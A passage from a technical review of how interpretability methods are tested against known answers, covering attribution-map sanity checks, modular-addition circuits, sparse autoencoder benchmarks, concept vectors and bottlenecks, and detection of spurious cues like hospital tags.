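g = f(x) − f(x − 0.01) ≈ 0.01 × ∂f/∂x

This answer key is almost the gradient multiplied by a constant, and normalizing the scores removes the constant. In the silhouettes, by contrast, the researchers removed whole wings and tails. They conclude that the best method depends on the kind of data, but their experiment changed both the data and the size of the intervention, so it cannot separate the two causes.

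On the time series, RISE had the highest overlap, 0.52, followed by LIME with 0.44. KernelSHAP scored 0.007, which the researchers suggest may be because it treated up to 1,251 points in time as separate features. The time-series network was much less accurate than the other two networks, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.63. The answer key is still valid because it describes what the network does, whether or not its predictions are correct.

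Similar datasets are now appearing for medicine. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) generates artificial images with known attributes to test whether medical models make correct predictions for the right reasons.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Another kind of test requires no correct map. If an attribution map shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. In one version, called cascading, they randomized the layers in order from the output to the input, keeping each one random as they went. In the other, called independent, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

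They used Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared two maps by ranking the pixels in each by score and calculating the correlation between the rankings, with and without the signs of the scores. They also used two measures of visual similarity.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomized, so both methods passed. The maps from guided backpropagation and from its combination with Grad-CAM stayed almost the same, even when every layer was random. These maps could not help anyone find a fault in the network, because a network that had learned nothing would produce nearly the same maps.

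Integrated Gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results. The correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but it stayed high if the signs of the scores were ignored, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several rounds of randomization. With a black baseline, both methods give the black background of a handwritten digit a score of 0 whatever the weights are, so maps from two unrelated networks agree on most of the image, and a viewer can still see the digit in both.

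In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The networks memorized more than 95 percent of the wrong labels but were no better than chance on new images. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit, which a user could easily find convincing.

Some of these maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any trained model. A small network shows why. Suppose it slides one 3-by-3 filter w over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

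∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is not. In a uniform area, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. The edge can therefore appear in the map even if the filter is random.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later repeated the test with eight methods. Randomizing the weights changed the maps from DeepLIFT and from all the tested methods that leave the backward pass unmodified. The paper also notes that randomization may make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier, which could by itself make two maps differ.

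Passing the test is weak evidence, because a method that returned new random numbers every time would also pass. The cascading version leaves the layers near the input trained until late in the process, so even a faithful map might keep some of its structure. That doesn't explain guided backpropagation's failure, because it failed even when all the layers were random.

### Did the pictures cause the failure?

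Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task could have caused the failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network, like a trained one, may respond mainly to the digit. The two networks would then have similar maps even if the attribution method were perfectly faithful to both.

They propose averaging the comparison over different tasks t that could involve the same image x:

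Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

Here S is the map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. A method is insensitive to the model if this difference is zero. Yona and Greenfeld looked for tasks in which a trained network should respond to different things than a random network does.

In one experiment, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the added shape. They also paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of the two determine the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the pictures with two objects it highlighted the object that determined the label.

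These experiments show that guided backpropagation's output depends on the model in some cases, but they cover only two attribution methods, and the evidence is example maps without a numerical score. The original result still holds for ordinary photographs with one central object, where a user who sees a crisp outline of a bird cannot tell whether it reflects anything the network learned. Yona and Greenfeld's wider conclusion, that the test gives no reason to prefer either method once both pass, is more persuasive.

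### Why the rankings differ

The test results are most consistent for input times gradient. It had the largest errors on hand-built networks with meaningful zeros or a logical OR, and in the *FunnyBirds* comparison it had the lowest order score of the four methods on all three networks. It scored perfectly only in simpler hand-built cases where the local slope gives the right answer.

Most other methods rank differently from test to test. Integrated Gradients was exact on five of the six hand-built behaviors and did well overall on the drawn birds, but it was the worst at finding trigger words. Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test, but on ResNet-50 its ordering of the bird's parts was only slightly better than chance. The plain gradient also passed and was almost perfect on the table of three features, but in BlockMNIST it highlighted a block that the network did not need.

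Much of this variation comes from what each test counts as importance:

| Test | What counts as important | What this favors |
|---|---|---|
| *XAI-Units*, numerical features | The effect of resetting features to a reference value | Methods that use the same reference |
| Shapes in crowded scenes | Every pixel of the shape | Maps that fill the whole object |
| *FunnyBirds* | The effect of removing a whole part | Methods that respond to large changes |
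| Table of three features | The effect of one small step | The plain gradient |
| Weight randomization | No answer key, only a change in the map | Methods with noisy or unstable maps |

How a method is run can matter as much as how it is defined. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP are meant to estimate the same values, but in the conflict test Shapley sampling had an error of 0.06 and KernelSHAP had an error of 0.47, so most of the gap probably comes from how they estimate those values. LIME's high AUC on silhouettes also depended on a program that had already located the bird in the image.

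A benchmark is therefore most useful when its interventions resemble the changes the user is asking about. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier would still recognize a blackbird without its red patch can learn more from the *FunnyBirds* results than from the table of three features. The ranking may still not hold for a different network, so the user should repeat the test on a network of the same type as their own.

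## Testing embeddings and concepts where the right answer is known

Testing an attribution map requires knowing which inputs matter, and testing an embedding or a concept requires knowing what a direction in a layer stands for, or whether a value labeled "triangle" depends on a triangle. Researchers can know this when a task is simple enough to work out completely, or when they use artificial data whose features they chose.

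### Numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a small transformer learned to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. As in Hinton's family trees, the input code makes all the numbers equally different from one another, so any order among the embeddings comes from training. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so the researchers could check an explanation on all of them.

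The network trained on 30 percent of the pairs and soon memorized them. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

To read the finished embeddings, Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably present, and the later parts of the network used five of them. A wave of frequency k gives the number a two coordinates:

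(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/113

These points lie on a circle, and each step from one number to the next is k/113 of a turn. Adding 113 returns to the same point, so a circle suits sums that wrap around, like the hours on a clock.

On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles, which the network can do by multiplying coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

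The attention layer and the neurons compute these products approximately. The last step computes the logit for each candidate answer c as a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies w. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. If all five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) have equal weight, the same wrong answer scores a total of 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

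The weights fit this account. The matrix that turns neuron activations into logits has almost exactly ten directions, two for each frequency. The activations along each direction match the predicted wave, with 93 to 98 percent of the variance explained. However, a close fit does not prove that the network relies on the waves, so the researchers also changed the network and measured its loss, which started at 0.00000024:

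| Change | Effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with their formulas | Rises 3% |
| Remove all other frequencies from the logits | Falls 70% |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' output | Falls 50% |
| Remove those ten directions | Rises to 5.27, worse than random guessing |

This is unusually strong evidence for an interpretation of an embedding, because it covers the whole path from input to output. The falls in loss also show that the formula is slightly better at addition than the network, so it leaves out some of the network's errors. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work. It also relied on trigonometry that suits this task, and no comparable theory exists for recognizing birds.

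### The same circles, different calculations

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition with remainders after division by 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other always gave both numbers equal attention. Both learned circular embeddings, but only the network with ordinary attention seemed to add angles, a method the researchers call the Clock. The other used a method they call the Pizza, which starts by averaging the two embeddings:

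midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the center of the circle, and the angle of that line depends only on the sum. The network can find the line with absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily. But the midpoint's distance from the center depends on the difference between the numbers. If the numbers are opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is the center and the angle is lost. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint but different answers. Using several circles reduces this problem. The Pizza network was right 32.8 percent of the time with one circle and 91.4 percent with three.

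When the researchers isolated single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the logits, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. Gradients also distinguished the two networks. The Pizza algorithm treats its inputs symmetrically, so the gradients for the two embeddings should be the same. Their average cosine similarity was 0.99 in the network with equal attention and 0.33 in the other. A plot of the embeddings would have shown circles in both networks, but not how the later layers used them.

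Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task in these experiments had circular embeddings. In others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves.

Later researchers dispute how different the Clock and the Pizza are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of one abstract algorithm. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and combining the groups singles out the right one. This is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' results, because an abstract algorithm can have several implementations. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further, concluding from a comparison of hundreds of trained circuits that both kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm,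 with geometrically equivalent representations. So researchers may disagree about what counts as the same explanation even when they can test every input.

### Dictionaries with known entries

Nanda and colleagues found the relevant directions by hand, whereas sparse autoencoders are meant to find such directions automatically. Researchers can test an autoencoder by inventing a set of features, mixing them into vectors and checking which features its dictionary recovers.

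In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mixed 3,200 features, each a random direction, into vectors of 100 numbers, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity to some dictionary entry was above 0.8.

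When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 percent of the variance in the vectors but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent. TopK allows a fixed number of active entries for each vector, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real networks, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other designs 7 to 9 percent, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. All four designs still explained about 71 percent of the variance, so good reconstruction was not evidence that a dictionary had found the right features.

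*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports better results on a larger test, with 16,384 features in vectors of 768 numbers. Many of the features form trees, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if a general one such as "dog" is. The dictionaries have only 4,096 entries, because dictionaries for real language models probably also have fewer entries than there are features.

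The main score is the F1 of each entry as a detector for the feature it matches best. F1 combines precision (how often the feature is present when the entry is active) with recall (how often the entry is active when the feature is present). The best design, Matryoshka, scored about 0.88. It trains nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the vectors without the rest, which encourages the earliest entries to represent general features. Linear probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the vectors contained the information needed to detect them. Allowing more entries to be active at once raised recall but lowered precision.

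A dictionary with 4,096 entries can match at most a quarter of the features, even with an F1 of 0.88, because the score does not count the features that no entry matches. Korznikov and colleagues count every feature, which partly explains why Matryoshka did so badly in their test. Their features also overlap about 2.5 times as much, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's approximation that the overlap between N random directions in D dimensions grows as √(ln N / D).

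Dictionaries also merge features, partly because merging them can reduce the sparsity penalty. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the vector for a golden retriever is the sum of both. Two separate entries would each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2, while a single entry pointing along the sum needs only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favors the combined entry. The "dog" entry may then be active for every dog except golden retrievers, an error called absorption. Designs that limit the number of active entries also favor merging, because one entry uses less of the limit than two.

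Another error, called hedging, occurs when a dictionary is too small and an entry for one feature absorbs part of a correlated feature that has no entry. In *SynthSAEBench*, stronger random correlations between features improved reconstruction in most designs but slightly lowered F1 scores.

In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes giving the benchmark to Claude Opus 4.6, which experimented with new designs largely on its own. Its designs raised the F1 score to 0.97, about the same as the probes. The average cosine similarity between the entries and their matching features rose from 0.78 to 0.84. A dictionary trained using the true record of when each feature was active reached about 0.87, so little of the remaining error comes from detecting features at the wrong times. Chanin suspects that some of the gains are specific to this synthetic dataset, and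 early results on language models were mixed.

On real language models, researchers have to use indirect scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses the synthetic features to check some of these scores. One score measures how much of a misleading correlation disappears when researchers switch off the dictionary entries responsible for it. When they switched off many entries, better dictionaries tended to score worse. Scores based on simple probes were more reliable, but were still poor at distinguishing similar designs.

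Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on language models while keeping either the dictionary directions or the activation patterns at or near random values. Descriptions of the resulting dictionary entries scored 0.87 for predicting when the entries were active, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. A readable description is therefore weak evidence that an entry corresponds to a feature of the network.

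### Concept vectors on clothes and shapes

A concept activation vector depends on labeled examples, so researchers can test it by controlling what those examples and the training images contain. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) built Textured Fashion-MNIST by adding patterns to small pictures of clothes. In the training images, T-shirts had spirals, other shirts had zigzags, and the remaining clothes had dots or stripes, so a network could use the pattern to recognize a T-shirt.

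To find the right answer for a picture, the researchers shifted its pattern slightly, for example 10 percent of the way from spirals to zigzags, and recorded how the network's output changed. They compared these changes with the sensitivities from TCAV, which are derivatives, and from their own method, RCAV. RCAV takes a full step along the concept vector:

sensitivity = p(a + 10v) − p(a)

Here a is the picture's vector at the chosen layer, v is the concept vector scaled to length 1, and p is the class probability that the rest of the network computes. The score is the share of pairs of pictures that a method puts in the right order of sensitivity, with 50 percent expected by chance:

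| Images | RCAV | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes with patterns | 64% | 53% |
| Tissue samples with altered contrast | 92% | 45% |

In the tissue experiment, every cancerous training sample had increased contrast, which gave the network another shortcut. A derivative was almost useless for predicting how much a small change in pattern or contrast would affect the network's output for a given picture. TCAV was meant for whole classes, and these results do not rule out that use. RCAV's 64 percent is also a modest success, since only the patterns changed.

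Pfau and colleagues also used ordinary photographs to test concepts that should not matter, such as colors for aprons and textures for sharks. All of these concepts passed TCAV's significance test. The researchers then replaced that test with one that compares the real score with scores obtained by repeatedly shuffling the labels of the concept examples. None of the concepts passed the new test after a correction for multiple tests. However, the researchers chose these pairs by intuition, and the network may use color to recognize some aprons.

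*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduces another test set, Elements, made up of computer-generated images of simple shapes. The researchers control properties such as the shapes' color, texture and position, and they know how each class depends on them. They used Elements and photographs to study three properties of concept vectors.

Concept vectors can be inconsistent across layers, so a step along the "striped" vector in one layer may not have the same effect as a step along the "striped" vector in the next. A single ReLU can cause this, because its output stays at 0 when a step raises its input from −2 to −1 but rises by 1 when the same step raises its input from 1 to 2. No fixed vector in the next layer can match both effects, so a concept's importance may depend on which layer the researcher chose.

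Concept vectors can also be entangled. Suppose a layer has one number for redness and another for triangles, and 80 percent of the triangle examples are red but only 20 percent of the other examples are. The difference between the average vectors is then (0.6, 1) instead of (0, 1). If a class depends only on redness, with a gradient of (1, 0), its sensitivity to "triangle" is 0.6 for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1 even though triangles have no effect on the class.

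Finally, concept vectors can depend on position, because convolutional layers record where a filter responded. If every striped example has its stripes on the left, the vector mainly represents stripes on the left and may fail to show that a class depends on stripes on the right. Nicolson and colleagues also use this dependence to test whether a model treats a concept the same way wherever it appears, by making separate vectors for different positions.

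### Bottlenecks on independent concepts

In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with three numbers, a bottleneck with concepts for only two of them leaked information about the label. A short calculation shows that correlated concepts need not be the cause.

Assume that the signs of the three numbers are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. When the label is "yes" (at least two numbers are positive), the two known signs are equally likely to be both positive or mixed. When it is "no", they are equally likely to be mixed or both negative. A random "yes" case and a random "no" case therefore tie a quarter of the time, and otherwise the "yes" case ranks higher:

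AUC = 0.75 + 0.25 × ½ = 0.875

This is the score Mahinpei and colleagues found for the true yes-or-no values. The two concepts contain no information about the third sign, so the higher score of the soft values must come from leakage.

A concept value can also depend on the wrong part of the image. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) drew images with one, two, four or eight positions, each containing a triangle or a square. The concepts represent which shape is at each position. Because the shapes are independent of one another, a concept should depend only on the pixels at its own position.

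To test this, the researchers left those pixels alone and searched for the changes elsewhere that would most alter the concept's predicted probability. All the models had predicted every concept correctly, yet the average change was at least 0.4 and exceeded 0.9 in models with seven layers. Depth mattered more than the number of weights or how much of the image each neuron could receive information from. Neither penalizing large weights nor training on adversarial images solved the problem without reducing accuracy.

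Such a search produces images unlike any in the training data, so the researchers also covered whole shapes. The table shows the average change in a concept's predicted probability:

| Model | Worst change to other pixels | Covering the concept's own shape | Covering another shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, seven layers | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
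| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The standard model did well when the test simply covered a shape. In the two newer designs, covering an unrelated shape affected predictions almost as much as covering the right one. Raman and colleagues consider these designs promising because they were harder to fool with a deliberate search, but their response to unrelated shapes matters more to someone who wants to know what a concept value is based on.

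With eight positions, there are 256 combinations of shapes. The researchers varied how many of these combinations the training set contained. They then measured the largest difference between the model's predictions for any two images with the same true value for a concept. The difference was only 0.06 when the training set contained half of the combinations, and it was larger when the set contained fewer.

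They also give a formula for how well a model could predict a concept without looking at it. Suppose that each of s other concepts, when it takes a certain value, predicts the missing one with an error of at most α, and that each takes that value with a probability of at least β. Then some model that uses only the other concepts has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ

For example, if α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and s = 10, the error is at most 0.08, so a model could be right about "triangle" at least 92 percent of the time while ignoring triangles completely. Its concept accuracy would not reveal the problem. The bound's second term requires the other concepts to occur independently of one another. Similar tests on photographs are harder to interpret because concepts in photographs are naturally correlated.

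Concept labels are expensive, so it would help if a model could learn the same factors without them. In *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) compared concept-based methods with methods for learning disentangled embeddings. They used computer-generated images of shapes, where the right answers are the settings used to generate each image, such as shape, size and position. Neither approach was reliably better. Both kinds of method could need a lot of data, and their results could depend on the task or on how the researchers encoded the concepts.

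The training task can affect what an embedding contains, because a classifier may discard whatever it does not need, as Hinton's network did with people's sex. A network trained only to name shapes may not keep their positions. A disentanglement method usually learns to redraw the image, so it must keep the positions, but it may spread each one over several numbers. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabeled images alone cannot determine which numbers should represent which factor.

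### Faults in the data and faults in the method

A failure that persists when the concepts are independent cannot come from correlations between them. By that standard, the failures have different causes:

| Failure | Main cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Soft concept values leak the label | Method | It happens with concepts that say nothing about the missing information |
| Distant pixels can change a concept value | Method | It happens with independent shapes and gets worse with depth |
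| A model infers one concept from others | Data | It decreases when training includes more combinations |
| One concept's vector partly represents another | Data | The concepts occur together in the examples |
| TCAV misjudges individual pictures | Method | A full step works better than a derivative |
| A dictionary misses rare features | Method | It happens with independent features |
| A dictionary merges general and specific features | Both | The features occur together, and sparsity rewards merging them |

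More varied training images can reduce the failures that come from data, but real birds limit how varied the images can be. The 112 attributes in the bird task have about 5 × 10³³ possible combinations. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so their training data contained at most 200 of these combinations.

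## Experiments that compare the kinds on the same models

Most tests of attribution maps use different networks and answer keys from most tests of concepts, so comparing their scores cannot show which kind of explanation is more useful. A direct comparison must use the same network and the same question for both. Several experiments test whether a network relies on a cue it should ignore, such as a caption or a hospital's tag, because researchers can add the cue to the training data themselves.

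### Captions on photographs

Kim and colleagues compared attribution maps with TCAV, which tests how sensitive a class's score is to a concept. They wrote captions at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They then trained four networks, each on a version of the photographs with a different share of the correct captions replaced by random words, from none to all. A cab might have the caption "rabbit", for example.

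A network could learn to use the photograph, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers tested each network on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network had mainly used the photograph. By this standard, all four networks recognized cabs from the photograph. For cucumbers, the results varied between networks, and accuracy without captions was higher when the training captions had been less reliable.

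The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. The researchers made one concept direction from photographs of the class and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. The photograph concept scored high for cabs in every network, while its score for cucumbers rose as the captions became less reliable.

The researchers then showed 50 people recruited online attribution maps made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The maps came from the network whose captions had always been right and the network whose captions had always been random. Each person made six judgments, one for each combination of class and method. Each time, they looked at four photographs with their maps and rated how important the photograph and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. They were very confident roughly as often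 when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method led people to the right answer, the other did not.

The answer key is weaker than these results suggest, because accuracy without captions shows only that the photograph is enough. Suppose a network's logit for "cab" is 2 if the photograph shows a cab, plus 3 if the caption reads "cab", and likewise for the other classes. Without captions, the network recognizes every cab, so by this test it relies on the photograph. But with a correct caption, 3 of the 5 points come from the caption, and the network would classify a cab captioned "cucumber" as a cucumber. People who looked at maps of the network with reliable captions tended to think the caption mattered more for cabs. The study counted this as a mistake, but they may have been right.

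The network trained on random captions is a better test because it had no reason to use the captions. People looking at its maps saw no clear difference in importance between the cab and its caption, which is stronger evidence that the maps were hard to read.

The researchers also tested the two methods differently. They asked people to interpret the maps but compared the TCAV scores directly with the key, and nobody tested whether people could interpret the scores. A closer comparison would have added up the attribution inside and outside the caption, which requires no human judgment. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can misread attribution maps, but weaker evidence that the maps lacked the information.

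### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a larger comparison with a stricter check on what each model used. Their models estimated age groups from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, and identified dog breeds. The researchers added a cue to the training images of one class ("pre-puberty" for the hand X-rays). The cue was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

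To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model had put in another class, then recorded how often the prediction changed to the cue's class. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85 percent of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10 percent of the time for every cue and class. This test avoids the problem with the caption experiment because it shows that the cue can override the rest of the image.

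They tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look, on which they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Their detection measure compares a faulty model's map with a mask that marks only the cue. One of their false-alarm measures compares a normal model's map with the same mask. Both use images that contain the cue. The table gives the two scores for the tag, with the faulty model first:

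| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

A user doesn't know whether the model is faulty, so the difference between the two numbers matters more than the first number alone. By the first number, the methods detect the tag fairly well, especially guided backpropagation. The difference is 0.21 for Integrated Gradients on hands but at most 0.07 for dogs, where the plain gradient matched the tag better when the model did not rely on it. Some of the similarity may have nothing to do with the tag, because a mostly blank map resembles a mostly blank mask.

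The blur was harder to detect. Across the three tasks, the similarity between the faulty models' maps and the mask was only 0.13 to 0.35. The appendix also lists much higher values for blurred hand X-rays under a differently named measure, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even a perfect map would mark the background without showing that its blurriness mattered.

A third measure is for users who do not know about the cue and have only images without it. It compares the maps of faulty and normal models on such images, so a high value means that the faulty model's map looks normal. For the tag, guided backpropagation scored 0.64 to 0.75 and the other methods 0.32 to 0.42. A low score does not help users much either, because the maps may differ for reasons unrelated to the tag, and a map cannot mark a tag that isn't in the image.

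The researchers used TCAV to test the cue alongside ordinary concepts, which in the hand X-rays were regions that a radiologist examines, such as the wrist and the finger joints. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When the researchers left the cue out of the concept list, the scores for the ordinary concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and normal models, so a user who didn't think to test for a tag would have had no warning.

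They also ranked training images by their estimated influence on a prediction. When the test image contained the cue, the most influential images for a faulty model tended to contain it too. But a larger share of them belonged to the correct class, which could reassure a user who looked only at the labels.

### False alarms from TCAV

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV is less likely than attribution maps to raise false alarms, but their evidence is hard to interpret. On their false-alarm measure, they report that the concept rankings of the normal and faulty models are statistically indistinguishable. By their own definition, this would indicate a problem.

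Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, found that TCAV gave clear false positives on simpler images. Each image contained a horizontal or vertical bar in red or green. One network classified the bar's orientation correctly in every test image, and color was unrelated to the label. TCAV still gave color a statistically significant score in two of the network's three layers. When the researchers repeated the procedure with new samples of concept examples, irrelevant concepts often scored 0 or 1 instead of about 0.5.

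The sensitivities to color were smaller than those to orientation, but the TCAV score does not depend on their size. So a high TCAV score for a hospital tag does not by itself establish that the model relies on the tag, but it is a reason to add the tag to some images and see whether the predictions change.

### Two hundred people judge a model

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations to reject a faulty model. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw predictions from a dog-breed model, either with one kind of explanation or with none, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned half the groups about possible misleading cues. The median ratings were:

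| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. Without a warning, no group clearly rejected it.

However, the table doesn't show that TCAV was better at separating faulty models from normal ones. With both TCAV and SmoothGrad, the median for the faulty model was one point lower than for the normal model, whether or not participants had a warning. TCAV users with a warning were more critical of both models. The methods may still have differed by amounts too small to show up in medians on a five-point scale.

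The rating may also be a poor measure of understanding. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report that people in their pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A participant who noticed the tag may have recommended the model anyway because its predictions were mostly right.

### Who has to think of the cue?

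One objection to these comparisons is that they give TCAV the right concept in advance, while users of an attribution map have to find the cue themselves. TCAV can test whether a model relies on a hospital tag only if someone already suspects the tag and collects images that contain it. Someone without that suspicion might still notice a bright patch over the tag in an attribution map.

The objection applies only partly to the caption experiment, because the researchers asked people specifically about the photograph and the caption. Participants who were warned in the dog-breed study also knew to look for misleading cues, yet those given SmoothGrad maps did not reject the faulty model. A user who also knew the exact position of the tag could compute the similarity to the mask on which the detection and false-alarm scores are based. Even then, the maps separated faulty models from normal ones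 only modestly on hands and hardly at all on dogs.

Finding the concepts automatically might remove TCAV's advantage. Adebayo and colleagues tried this with a method that cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The two kinds seem to suit different stages of an investigation. A map can suggest a cue to investigate if the cue is visible and occupies its own part of the image, and TCAV can then test that cue across the whole class. Neither is reliable for a cue that nobody suspects and that has no clear location, such as blur.

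### AxBench and language models

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many more methods on two small open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of four layers. Another language model wrote texts that contained each concept, and the tests also included difficult texts that used related words in a different sense.

The benchmark has two tasks. In detection, a method must give higher scores to texts that contain the concept, and the researchers measure this with AUC, for which 0.5 is chance. In steering, the method must make the model bring the concept into its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

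score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. These are average scores for some of the methods:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average vectors | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
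| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.426 | not tested |
| Input × gradient | 0.246 | not tested |

The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered poorly, as one would expect if the direction that best detects a concept differs from the direction that produces it. The difference between average vectors detected concepts as well as the probe did and steered more than twice as well. Detecting a concept in a layer is therefore weak evidence about how to change the model's behavior. Detection may not even require the model's vectors, since counting the words in the text gave an AUC of 0.914.

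Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatic descriptions of the sparse autoencoder's own dictionary entries, which could have favored the autoencoder. But choosing the best entry with labeled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the descriptions were probably inaccurate or too narrow. Choosing entries this way did not improve steering.

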